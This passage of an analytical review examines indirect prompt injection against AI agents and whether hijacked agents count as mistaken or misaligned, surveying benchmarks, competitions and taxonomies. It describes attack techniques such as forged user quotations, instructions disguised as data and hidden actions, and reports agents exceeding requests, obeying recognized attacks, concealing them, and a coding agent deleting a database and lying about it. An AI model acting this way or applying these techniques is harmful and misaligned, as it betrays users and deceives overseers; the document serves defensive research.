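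The researchers then gave the emails to an assistant that could send replies. When the user had asked for replies, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B sent them over 97% of the time, as it should. When the user had asked only for a summary, it should have sent nothing, but it replied to 54.0% of the emails that falsely claimed authorization and 49.8% of those that didn't. A version of the model trained to resist injection did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1%. The false claim made little difference in either model. Most of the failure came from doing more than the user had asked.

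Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much harder to fool with these emails, so the researchers had a second copy of the model revise them. In each of 150 scenarios, the attacking copy made three separate runs of up to 15 attempts, with feedback after each attempt. It succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the unrevised emails. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email. Without further revision, the best emails also succeeded 92.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4.

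Another set of attacks was supposed to use only persuasion, without inventing quotations or agreements. These attacks rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but reached a 79.0% success rate on GPT-5.2. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat that figure with caution because the attacking model sometimes broke the rules by claiming that the user had agreed.

These numbers are alarming, but they are not evidence that the attacks were undetectable. Although the agent could not have known that the quoted message was forged, it could have known that the quotation arrived inside someone else's email and that the user had asked only for a summary. In one scenario, Claude identified the claim of authorization in the original email as a third party's assertion, but after the revision it treated a similar claim as something the user had "explicitly stated". That would have been a misattribution even if the quotation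 had been genuine.

The tests also don't include the pairs the theorem is about. Nobody had given the authorization the emails claimed, so an agent that sent replies only when the user's own request called for them would have had a perfect score. Measuring the trade-off would require some emails in which the claim was true and the user wanted the agent to act on it.

Two further experiments involved no attacker. In the first, a user let an agent handle certain requests from a colleague, who then asked for something outside that scope. With no earlier exchanges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 29.9% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2% and GPT-5.4 36.2%. After the agents had seen the colleague make between one and ten ordinary requests, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%. The agents remained about as willing to carry out requests within the scope.

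In the other experiment, a colleague's message contained a request for an internal task, which the user had authorized, and a request to contact an outsider, which the user had not. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of the 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside communication needed approval, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the other two models' rates fell to zero. Much of the apparent ambiguity therefore disappears when the agent has more history or the user is more explicit.

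Forged quotations and payment documents differ in what the user has delegated. An email has no authority over an assistant that is summarizing it, so the assistant can decline to act without deciding whether the email is deceptive. The payment agent can't do that, because the user told it to follow the document. A planted instruction is hardest to recognize when it appears in a source the user told the agent to follow and resembles the instructions the user expected to find there.

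Users often delegate in this way. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted tasks by how much the user left to outside content. When the user left the whole choice of action to it, as in "do everything on my to-do list", a standard attack on an undefended agent running on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time. When the user named the action, the rate was 63.9% or 43.3%, depending on whether the user also supplied all the details. Ma and colleagues also found that, once the user has delegated the action, an attacker can get planted text past filters that look for instructions by writing it as ordinary data.

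Even when a user delegates to a source, an agent could still detect some of the instructions planted in it. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, planted instructions in README files, which coding agents follow when they install software. On a commercially deployed agent, up to 85% of the attacks extracted private data. The agent was right to treat the file as a guide to installation, but installing legitimate software is very unlikely to require sending the user's personal records to a stranger. *No More, No Less* (2026) finds a similar weakness in command-line agents, which often complete the user's task but also carry out unrelated directives they meet on the way. An agent could at least notice that these directives are unrelated to its task.

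### When the content provider is the attacker

In the attacks described so far, the attacker planted instructions in someone else's document or inbox. An agent that could establish who wrote each line would catch most of these attacks, but that wouldn't help when the attacker is the service the user chose to consult.

The seller in Wang and colleagues' experiment planted directions in its own product text but changed no facts about any product. The assistant matched the user's needs to features the product really had, and these matches accounted for much of its persuasive effect. When the researchers replayed a set of 43 proposals, simulated users accepted 90.7% of those with a correct match. They rejected every control proposal with a wrong or generic match, even when it was long and detailed. Across the full experiment, the seller's text increased approval even for products that were weaker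 and more expensive than their rivals, though the increase was smaller for these products.

The influence could also last through a conversation. In 25 tasks where the provider wanted something from the user, such as unpaid work or a recurring commitment, the assistant promoted the provider's goal in 92% of conversations, up from 32%. Full approval by the simulated user rose from 8% to 24%.

An agent could have recognized the text in this experiment, because a product listing shouldn't contain instructions for somebody else's assistant. But if the seller replaced those instructions with a very persuasive description, there would be no instruction to detect, and an honest seller with a good product might write the same thing. There is probably no sharp boundary between injection and advertising.

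An agent has even less evidence of an attack when the attacker has tampered with one of its tools. Siu and colleagues describe a shopping agent that places an order correctly, but the ordering tool secretly sends the goods to the attacker's address and returns a false confirmation. They class this separately from injection because the attacker corrupts the tool rather than planting an instruction.

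Test designers may also leave out the attacks that are hardest to recognize. Li and colleagues criticize AgentDojo for putting an attack in the main text of a website whose owner is innocent, which makes it unclear whether the owner or an intruder wrote the words. They allow website attacks only in places open to outsiders, such as advertising banners. This is a reasonable view of what most attackers can do, but intruders sometimes get into a site's main text, and these tests don't measure how an agent handles that.

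### What the payment agent can see

Suppose the payment document has 40 lines, each with a supplier's name, an amount and an account number, and the intruder has added or altered one of them. The agent has its system prompt, the user's request to pay suppliers as the document directs, and the document's text, marked as tool output. The marker is correct, but it applies equally to all 40 lines, and the planted line looks like the others, so the agent can't use either the marker or the text to pick it out. *The Devil is in the Context* calls this kind of attack content-only manipulation, in which the agent takes the action it would have taken anyway, but with one detail changed by the attacker.

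Several other facts could help to settle the matter:

| Evidence | Does the agent have it? |
|---|---|
| Who typed the line | Only if the tool returns the document's edit history |
| The account the supplier used before | Only if the agent can read past payments or invoices |
| Whether the user knows of a change of bank | No, unless it asks |
| The supplier's confirmation, through contact details the user already had | No, unless someone gets in touch |

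None of this is in the context as described, so the case passes the test, because a legitimate instruction could look the same to the agent. Whether an agent can detect a planted line depends on the deployment as well as on the line. If the tool had returned an edit history showing that an outsider added the line that morning, and the agent paid anyway, it would have missed evidence it could see.

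Partial evidence can't establish that the line is planted, but it can give the agent a reason to check before paying. For example, an old invoice with a different account number shows that the account has changed, but not that anything is wrong. An edit history can mislead if the intruder used a colleague's login.

### Asking or declining

An agent that can't verify an instruction doesn't have to obey it. It could ask the user, or pay the other 39 suppliers and report that it had left one out. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since the user's answer would be new evidence that might distinguish the two situations.

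Researchers have often instructed agents not to ask the user before acting. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian told the agent they attacked to take actions it judged appropriate without asking the user. Li and colleagues added a similar instruction because their agents kept stopping for confirmation and leaving tasks unfinished. These instructions make sense for measuring what autonomous agents do, but we can't tell from the results what the same agents would have done if they had been free to ask.

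The usual reply is that constant asking defeats the purpose of delegating. If the agent asks about every line an intruder might have written, it will ask about all 40, and the user might as well make the payments themselves. Dhouib and colleagues count it as a failure when an agent asks for a code it could have fetched itself, and most users would agree.

This reply is a good objection to having the agent ask whenever a planted instruction is possible. It is much weaker if the agent asks only when something has changed and a mistake would be serious. If two of the 40 suppliers have new account numbers, an agent that can see past payments needs to ask only two questions. OpenAI's rule that the model should ask first about an instruction that might be intended but could do serious damage seems to cover this case, and the agent can follow it without suspecting anyone.

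Asking the user doesn't fully solve the problem, though. The user may know no more than the agent, and someone who just glances at the same document will probably approve the payment. None of the 15 participants in a small study by Kao and colleagues detected the instructions planted in README files. *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found that asking a question can also give the attacker another way in, because planted text can arrive along with the answer. The check has to use evidence that the attacker doesn't control, such as a call to the supplier on a number the user already had.

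An agent that could not have recognized a planted instruction might therefore still have been able to avoid acting on it. If it pays a changed account without checking, it may have been careless, even if nothing in front of it showed that the line was planted. On the narrow reading of "knowingly", this is still a mistake, because the agent did not know it was doing anything wrong.

Under the broad reading, the payment counted as a mistake because the reason for the harm, who typed the line, was extrinsic to the model, and because the designers were happy for the agent to follow the document. But suppose the developer wants its agents to confirm changes of account, and training has left this one with a habit of skipping the check. That habit is in the model and the designers would not endorse it, so the payment could count as misalignment under the broad reading, even though the planted line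 was undetectable.

If the operator told the agent not to ask and gave it no payment records, the agent had no way to check the instruction, so any carelessness was the operator's.

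## How other classification schemes file hijacked agents

Google DeepMind's researchers are nearly alone in distinguishing mistake from misalignment by what the AI system knew. Most other schemes classify a hijacking by who meant harm or by the weakness the attacker used, so they usually treat an agent that recognized the intrusion the same as one that could not have detected it.

### The International AI Safety Report

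The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an official international scheme. More than 100 experts contribute to it, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominate advisers. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks come from the way AI changes institutions and people's behavior. The report discusses injection under both malicious use and malfunctions, each time in a box beside the main text.

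One box is in the section on cyberattacks, which is mostly about criminals who use AI to attack other systems. According to this box, AI systems can be targets too. The second box is in the section on reliability, which covers unintended failures such as citing court cases that don't exist. According to the second box, attackers can also cause failures on purpose, and planted instructions can make an agent act against its user's intentions.

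The glossary defines malicious use as using something to cause harm intentionally, and a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended, with incorrect or harmful results. The first definition doesn't mention the user, so it covers the stranger who wrote the footer in the travel-note case. The second applies even if someone asked for the harm. The travel-note case is therefore both, whereas DeepMind's definitions would have to be changed to allow a similar double label.

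The payment document is harder to classify. The intruder's part is clearly malicious use, but whether the agent malfunctioned depends on which of the user's intentions we count. The agent followed the document as the user intended, but some of the money the user meant for suppliers went to a thief.

Bengio and colleagues discuss misalignment under malfunctions, one of their three main categories, mainly as something that makes people more likely to lose control of AI. They define it as a "propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions", values or norms. An agent with a lasting tendency to obey text in tool outputs seems to meet that definition, much as it meets DeepMind's when read broadly. But they put their box on hijacked agents in the reliability section. None of these definitions mentions what the AI knew.

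### A weakness that attackers exploit

Bengio and colleagues list the US government's agent-hijacking tests among efforts to fill gaps in the evidence on reliability. CAISI, which ran those tests, calls hijacking a security risk and traces it to the mixing of trusted instructions with untrusted data. An agent that complies counts as hijacked whether or not it noticed the intrusion.

CAISI's staff distinguish hijackings by their consequences. The five malicious tasks they compared ranged from sending an untrusted recipient a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. They recommend examining the success rate for each task separately, because an attack that rarely works can still matter a great deal if it does enough damage. Sorting by consequence makes sense for someone deciding how much access to give an agent. Knowing why the agent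 complied might help that person predict the next attack, but it wouldn't change what the attacker could do with the access.

Security engineers call a program in this position a "confused deputy," meaning that someone with less authority has tricked it into using its own authority on their behalf. In an example from *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a programming assistant holds a digital key that lets it manage projects on GitHub, a site that hosts code. The key leaks to a second agent that is supposed to have fewer permissions. An attacker sends the second agent a carefully written request, and the agent uses the key to delete a private project or make it public.

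The travel-note agent fits this description well. It can read the user's project notes, and the stranger, who cannot, uses the agent's access by writing a footer. On the security view, the fault lies in a system that lets outsiders' text direct a program with this much access without checking whose purposes the access serves. A security engineer might say that asking whether the agent is aligned makes no more sense than asking whether a database is loyal when a visitor tricks it into running a command.

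But a database executes any valid command it receives, while a model may refuse. Hofer and colleagues' automated attack worked about nine times as often on a small open model as on GPT-5, so training makes a difference. Limits on access protect the user whichever model the agent runs on, which is a good reason to impose them, but the model's behavior may still need its own explanation.

The word "confused" also suggests that the agent doesn't know whose order it is following. That fits an agent that mistakes a disguised order for the user's, but not one that writes in its reasoning that the order came from someone else and then carries it out. Security engineers can still apply the term to both, because they care about whose authority the attacker used. The term is therefore not evidence that the agent was fooled.

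### Goal hijack and rogue agents

OWASP (2025), an open-source security community, drew on more than 100 contributors for its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which it presents as the most critical security risks facing AI agents. The first entry is "Agent Goal Hijack", which project co-lead Sotiropoulos describes as an agent being steered "toward someone else's objectives". He says this happens because agents interpret text as intent, so a small planted instruction can change the whole plan.

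The travel-note case belongs there, but planted instructions turn up in several other entries too, depending on which part of the system they affect:

- *Tool Misuse and Exploitation* covers agents that use permitted tools in harmful ways, sometimes because of injected content.
- *Unexpected Code Execution* includes a case in which Auto-GPT, an autonomous agent, ran an attacker's commands after reading a web page.
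- *Memory and Context Poisoning* covers text that an agent stores and acts on later.
- *Human–Agent Trust Exploitation* covers agents that pass misleading claims on to people. In Sotiropoulos's example, an assistant with a poisoned memory tells a finance worker that a supplier payment has passed its checks, and the worker approves a fraudulent payment.

The overlap is untidy, but it's useful to defenders, since protecting an agent's memory takes different work from restricting its tools.

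The last entry, "Rogue Agents", comes closest to misalignment. It covers an agent that becomes "misaligned or compromised" and acts independently, like an employee working against their own company. Sotiropoulos lists repeated injections, drift in the agent's behavior and compromised components as possible causes. In his example, which involves no attacker, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database. The customer said the agent then hid what it had done and lied about it.

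Vendors who explain the list to customers disagree about this entry. Indusface's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* restricts it to misalignment that develops without an attacker. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* includes cases that start with an injection and defines a rogue agent by how it acts afterward. Sotiropoulos's account supports PointGuard AI's reading. An agent that obeys one footer and returns to its work has had its goal hijacked, while one that keeps acting independently against its purpose has gone rogue. Neither label depends on whether the agent knew the instruction was illegitimate.

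Sotiropoulos also calls the effect of poisoned memory "persistent misalignment". Poisoned memory can make an agent act on an attacker's false information for weeks, and the agent may have no way to tell that the information is false. "Misalignment" here seems to mean only that the agent keeps doing what its owners don't want, which is close to the results-based standard that Mowshowitz prefers.

### How benchmarks divide the risks

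Researchers who build safety tests for agents usually classify prompt injection separately from both misuse and misalignment. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks covered by 40 such tests into ten categories. "Direct misuse" covers only harmful requests from the user, so "indirect prompt injection" is a separate category. "Goal misalignment" covers agents that follow the letter of a request but violate its spirit or an unstated safety constraint.

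They also record where the pressure to misbehave comes from:

| Source of pressure | Number of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The agent's environment, including planted instructions | 13 |
| Interaction among several agents | 9 |
| Incentives built into the task | 8 |
| The agent's own tendencies | 6 |
| The user | 4 |

Li and colleagues classify cases mainly by the attacker's route. If a harmful use of a tool could fit under either injection or tool misuse, they classify it by its root cause, not by what the agent visibly did. An agent that escapes its restricted environment by following instructions on a web page would therefore go under injection. OWASP's list can instead put such a case under whichever part of the system failed.

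Under the review's definition, an injection attack hijacks the agent "without the user's knowledge". The review considers the agent's own knowledge under goal misalignment, which includes agents that recognize they are violating a constraint and carry on. Its example comes from ODCV-Bench, a test that puts agents under pressure to meet performance targets. An agent that recognizes a planted instruction and obeys it resembles both categories. If we classify it by root cause, it belongs under injection, and its recognition of the instruction doesn't affect the label.

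The tests have the same gap, since most injection benchmarks score only the agent's actions. R-Judge measures recognition by giving a model 569 records of agents' interactions and asking it to identify the risks, but the model doesn't act in those situations. To apply the narrow reading of misalignment, we would need to measure recognition and compliance in the same agent during the same attack. Li and colleagues note that agents sometimes recognize that an action is unsafe and proceed anyway, but the tests they cite involve professional tasks, physical hazards and performance targets, not injection.

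They also ran 12 models on four benchmarks. If injection and misalignment share a cause, we might expect the models that are easiest to hijack to be among the most misaligned. The researchers found no sign of agreement among the four rankings. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.10. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest misalignment rate on ODCV-Bench, at 12%, but the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against it every time. Grok 4.20 had the highest misalignment rate, 67%, and the lowest attack success rate on AgentDojo, 40%. Li and colleagues take the results as a sign that resisting attacks and staying aligned without an attacker are distinct problems.

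They may be right, but this is weak evidence for it. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed every trial on one injection benchmark, AgentDojo, and passed all 50 on the other, InjecAgent. When results differ this much between two tests of the same risk, we can't infer much about whether different risks are related from differences in their test results.

Attackers' perfect scores on AgentDojo are also suspicious, because Hofer and colleagues' attack rarely succeeded against the older GPT-5. Li and colleagues defend the scores by pointing out that the models rank similarly across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. But a scoring error that affected every workplace would produce the same pattern.

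### Susceptibility as an alignment failure

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière (2025) argues under the heading "adversarial misalignment" that a model's vulnerability to hostile text shows how shallow its alignment is. This is nearly the opposite of the security engineers' view.

Millière's argument starts from the norms of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that developers commonly train into models. These norms can conflict. If a user preparing for a debate asks for arguments that would spread hatred, the model can't be both fully helpful and harmless. Developers train models by rewarding good responses to sample prompts, and Millière thinks this gives models habits of response but no real ability to weigh one norm against another. When norms conflict, the model follows the habit that the wording of its input triggers most strongly, and the attacker chooses that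 wording. Developers can train the model to resist each attack they discover, but attackers can keep finding new ones.

People face similar tricks. A caller with convincing credentials may press an employee for access to files before an urgent deadline, which sets the employee's duty to help colleagues against the duty to protect information. Millière thinks people generally resist them better than models do because people can stop and consider which duty matters more.

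Most of the paper is about jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, though Millière calls them prompt injection. Planted instructions come up only briefly, as one reason why building agents out of language models makes the problem worse. But Millière holds that alignment in deployed systems includes "resistance to instructions that violate privileged norms of behavior", and this requirement doesn't depend on who wrote the instructions.

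The argument works best for the crude case. An agent that weighed a web page's order against the user's interest in keeping passwords private would not send them. The argument works less well for the disguised case, where the agent misidentifies who is speaking before it weighs anything, though a careful agent might still wonder why its user wanted to send passwords to a stranger. In the undetectable case, the agent has no conflict to resolve, because being helpful, honest and harmless all appear to favor paying the supplier. Better moral reasoning would not reveal who typed the extra line, but it might lead the agent to check a change of account.

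Millière also considers the objection that models fall for absurd stories because they don't understand the world well enough to recognize them as absurd, which would make many successful attacks look like mistakes. Millière replies that plausible stories work too, and that models can usually identify the absurd ones when asked directly. If so, a model that falls for an absurd story usually has the knowledge it needs but fails to use it.

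In some of Millière's examples of jailbreaks, the written reasoning of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 included a safety concern, but its answer still supplied the harmful material. This resembles the recognized case, but these are selected examples from one early-2025 model, and they don't show how often it happens.

Millière defines alignment by behavior to avoid deciding whether a model has beliefs or intentions. The paper can therefore call a model misaligned without establishing what it knew, although what the model could recognize helps explain the failure.

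The comparison with people helps explain what went wrong more than it supports the label "misalignment". When a caller tricks an employee, we would normally say that the caller deceived the employee, not that the employee's goals conflicted with the company's. If alignment is about what a system tries to do, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest, an agent that mistakes a planted order for its user's may be aligned but gullible. If alignment is about how a system behaves under pressure, gullibility is itself a form of misalignment. Millière also uses "misuse" for what the malicious person does with the model, so "misuse" and "misalignment" describe different parts of the same event.

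### What each scheme sorts on

OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists planted instructions under "misaligned goals", which is close to Millière's classification. The table shows how each approach classifies a typical hijacked agent.

| Scheme | Where a hijacked agent goes | What decides it | Does the agent's knowledge matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use and malfunctions | Who intended harm, and whether the system worked as intended | No |
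| CAISI | Agent hijacking, a security risk | The weakness exploited: instructions mixed with data | No |
| Confused deputy | A security flaw | Whose authority the attacker used | No, though the name suggests the agent was fooled |
| OWASP | Usually Agent Goal Hijack | The weakness exploited and the part of the system affected | No |
| Li and colleagues | Indirect prompt injection | Where the harmful instruction came from | Not for injection; they mention it under goal misalignment |
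| Millière | Misalignment, exploited through misuse | Whether the model's behavior violates its norms | No, though it helps to explain the failure |
| OpenAI's *Model Spec* | Misaligned goals | Whether the agent pursues the goals of those it works for | No |

Because the classification leaves out what the agent knew, an investigator can classify most incidents from a log alone. But a company could record a hundred incidents under "Agent Goal Hijack" without learning whether its agents had failed to recognize the instructions as planted or had recognized this and obeyed anyway. The two problems would require different changes to the model, even if the company's first step in both cases was to restrict what the agents could do.

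## What attack tests and agents' written reasoning show

A log shows what a hijacked agent did, but often doesn't show how the agent interpreted the instruction it obeyed. Tests can reveal more because researchers write or collect the planted text, so they know exactly what the agent received. They can also repeat the same attack many times and, with some models, read the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. Most tests only count successful attacks, following the design of AgentDojo (2024).

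### A competition that rewarded concealment

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

The agent used tools such as email or a shop's order system in 18 of the 41 scenarios, wrote code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard in 8. The attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent would read. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and the attacker controls the body of a marketing email. The attacker wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

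In most scenarios, the agent had to take the harmful action and hide it from the user. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it gave any hint of the attack. Seven scenarios used only the action check, and two used only the reply check.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attackers would usually have a harder time, because the participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action they needed to trigger. Despite the low rates per attempt, participants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

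Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the second check in about 53% of those cases. When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply passed only about 24% of the time. Concealment makes an attack more dangerous because the user doesn't find out, but it isn't good evidence that the agent knew it was doing something wrong. The attacker wanted concealment and could ask for it in the planted text, so an agent that mistook the whole text for the user's own words would also keep quiet. An unconcealed hijacking doesn't show that the agent was innocent or had second thoughts either, since the agent may simply have listed everything it did.

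The organizers also switched off written reasoning for 10 of the 13 models, to be fair to models that don't have it. We can therefore learn a lot from the competition about how often agents comply, but very little about why they do.

### Rates in system cards

AI companies publish their own injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI updated its card for GPT-5.6 in August 2026. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), direct injection worked about 0.05% of the time on the Sol version. Planted instructions worked 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. The two sets of attacks differ, so the rates are only roughly comparable, but the gap suggests that training a model to resist attacks by its user doesn't protect it equally well against instructions planted by someone else.

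Attack success also depends heavily on the setting. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives separate results for different kinds of work. VentureBeat reported that an automated attacker that adapted to the model succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts when the agent was coding, and in 2.09% with additional safeguards. Professional red-teamers also attacked a browser agent in 129 web environments, and VentureBeat's headline figure for that test was 31% before safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its newer Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark.

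These figures can't be used to rank the companies, because each company chose its own attacks and settings. Even a rate of zero would not establish that an agent is reliable across settings, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the same caution about its alignment tests.

### What a success rate mixes together

An attack success rate doesn't separate agents that were fooled from agents that knowingly obeyed, and it can count an agent that tried to obey as one that resisted. AgentDojo's own check requires the agent to achieve the attacker's goal in full, so an agent that sends money to the attacker's account with the wrong subject line counts as having resisted. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second check that also counts partial compliance. When the small open model Qwen3-8B did banking tasks without written reasoning, the success rate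 was 34% on the official check and 48% on the second, which means many of the apparent refusals were failed attempts to obey.

An attack can also fail because the agent never sees it. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 20 tasks with an instruction planted in the first tool's output. None of the attacks succeeded, but in 9 of the 20 runs Haiku called no tools, so it never received the instruction. Four of those nine were deletion tasks, in which it declined the user's own request, said it lacked permission or suggested doing the job by hand.

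In the other 11 runs, Haiku called a tool but didn't comply. Rashidi distinguishes two ways this can happen. In *principled rejection*, the agent recognizes the instruction as illegitimate and declines it in its reasoning. In *incidental bypass*, the agent carries on with its task because the instruction doesn't fit it. An agent answering "Who am I meeting today?" may ignore an order to forward the calendar to a stranger only because forwarding has nothing to do with the question.

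Rashidi's measure counts the agent's steps and cannot distinguish rejecting an instruction from bypassing it. Even the example of principled rejection is doubtful. Haiku received an instruction to change someone's permissions, then replied that the audit was complete and no action was needed. The reply didn't mention the instruction, and that omission would be just as likely if Haiku had bypassed the instruction rather than rejected it.

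The difference matters because an attacker can get around a bypass by writing an instruction that suits the task. Rashidi's scenarios weakly support this. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini worked when the user wanted a summary of a financial report and the planted instruction was to submit the data to a supposed regulator. They never worked when the user wanted a thank-you email and the planted instruction was to send a secret copy to an outsider. There were only 20 scenarios, and they differed in other ways too, but the pattern is plausible.

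A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent can recognize planted instructions. A model that resists 99% of attacks may have recognized none of them, so its resistance doesn't show that it recognized the other 1% and obeyed anyway.

### Sorting 634 turns

An agent's written reasoning can help explain its response to a planted instruction in ways the success rate can't. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, researchers examined 634 turns, or single rounds of reasoning and action, from runs of Qwen3-8B. Each turn came just after the agent had received a planted instruction, and a probe had detected the injection in the model's activations. The researchers had another model, GPT-5.4, read the agent's reasoning and action in each turn and sort the turns into three groups.

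| Group | What GPT-5.4 looked for | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deliberation | The reasoning never considers the risk | 196 | 30.9% |
| Recognition without reaction | The reasoning recognizes the risk, but no successful defense follows | 298 | 47.0% |
| Successful defense | The agent explicitly decides against the instruction, and its action does not advance the attacker's goal | 140 | 22.1% |

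The largest group looks like the recognized case, but it is broader. GPT-5.4 could count an agent's reasoning as recognition if the agent noted a conflict with the original task, even if the agent might have believed that the user had changed their mind. The agent also didn't have to obey the planted instruction. The group includes any turn where the agent recognized the risk but didn't defend itself successfully, which could include turns where it did nothing harmful.

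The researchers then compared the groups with how each run ended. When a turn contained a successful defense, the attack eventually failed 92.9% of the time. But only 47.8% of the turns from runs in which the attack failed contained such a defense, which works out to 130 of 272 turns. In the other 142, the agent may have defended itself on a later turn, bypassed the instruction, or tried to follow it and failed.

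The same arithmetic shows that Qwen3-8B often wrote about the risk, or at least about a conflict, in runs where the attack succeeded, which is the more worrying combination. The first two groups contain 494 turns, and 142 of those came from failed attacks. Even if all 142 were in the recognition group, at least 156 turns in that group came from successful attacks.

This probably overstates how often agents in general behave this way. Qwen3-8B was the easiest to hijack of the eight models studied. Across the full set of attacks, it complied in 24.1% of the runs where it met a planted instruction, compared with 0.4% for the much larger GLM-5.2. The 634 turns also came from the settings that were hardest for it. And GPT-5.4 was given only the reasoning and action from a single turn, so it couldn't compare what the agent wrote with the planted text.

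### When the agent decides

Jia and colleagues tested whether agents settle on an action as soon as they read planted text, in which case any reasoning they write afterward would not affect what they do. They took runs from AgentDojo and stopped each one just after the agent received the planted instruction. They then rebuilt that point with a byte-identical prompt and let the agent continue from it eight times without written reasoning and four times with it. When continuations from the same point end differently, the difference must come from what the model generated after reading the instruction.

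Let *p*(*s*) be the probability that the agent complies when it continues from stopping point *s*, and let *ȳ* be the overall rate of compliance. The share of the variation in outcomes that is already fixed when the agent has read the instruction is

V = Var[*p*(*s*)] / (*ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*)).

Suppose the agent always complies from half of the stopping points and never from the other half. Then *ȳ* is ½, the variance of *p*(*s*) is ¼, and V is 1, so nothing after reading affects whether it complies. If instead it complies half the time from every point, *p*(*s*) doesn't vary and V is 0.

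Across 518 stopping points, V was 0.91 for Qwen3-8B without written reasoning and 0.62 with it. This means the outcome was nearly settled once the model had read the planted text if it wrote no reasoning, while a good part of it was still undecided if the model reasoned in writing.

Jia and colleagues then looked at stopping points where the continuations disagreed. They cut the agent's reasoning off partway and had the model complete it four times from each cut. On the banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning accounted for 36% of the remaining variation, the first half for 55%, and the first 70% for 62%. These figures are rough because they come from only 33 stopping points, but they show the decision forming gradually. What the model has already written affects what it does next, so its reasoning isn't just a justification made up after the decision.

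Reasoning does not reliably protect models from these attacks. Turning it on lowered the attack success rate from 42% to 32% for Qwen3-8B, but raised it from 62% to 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 6% to 51% for a small Nemotron model. Models also differ in how much is settled at reading. For Gemini, V was only 0.52 even without reasoning.

When Qwen3-8B reasoned, 28% of the stopping points led to compliance in some continuations but not in others, even though the model and the text it had received were the same each time. Dziemian and colleagues saw something similar when they reran successful attacks on the same models and many of the attacks failed.

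This makes the labels harder to apply. DeepMind's test for misalignment, which examines only the model and a given input, still works on the broad reading of "knowingly". On the narrow reading, an agent given the same input might recognize a planted instruction in one run and miss it in the next. We would then have to grade each run separately, and could give only a probability that the model recognizes a particular attack.

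### Innocent explanations

Agents sometimes argue in their reasoning that a planted instruction is legitimate. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes several examples from tests on copies of six popular websites. The planted text urged the agent to click a button or link that led to the attacker's site. The agents clicked in 25% of tests on average, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

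In one test, the user asked for a restaurant's negative reviews. The attacker had replaced the text of four reviews with a notice, apparently from an administrator, saying that visitors had to accept terms and conditions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote that there seemed to be "some kind of policy announcement blocking access to the full content". It concluded that it needed to accept the terms to see the reviews, and clicked. In another test, DeepSeek-R1 was looking for a new deadline in an email. It reasoned that a planted button would reveal the rest of the message, and clicked it.

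If we take their explanations at face value, both agents missed the attack. The explanations are somewhat plausible, since many websites do make visitors accept terms before showing them anything. But in the first test, the terms appeared four times where customers' reviews should have been, so Claude had enough information to recognize the instruction as illegitimate. It seems not to have done so, which is a mistake on the narrow reading.

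The official wording may really have misled Claude, rather than serving as an excuse for a click it was going to make anyway. In a related task, where the planted text was friendly instead of official, the same model wrote that the reviews looked suspicious, didn't click, and told the user that they appeared to be spam. If it had simply been inclined to click and invent a reason, it would probably have done so there too.

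These examples are weak evidence because Korgul and colleagues picked them from thousands of runs, and the difference between them could be chance. In two runs with identical planted text, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote in one that it needed to click the link as the page instructed, and in the other that the link seemed to be a distraction to ignore.

### What written reasoning can prove

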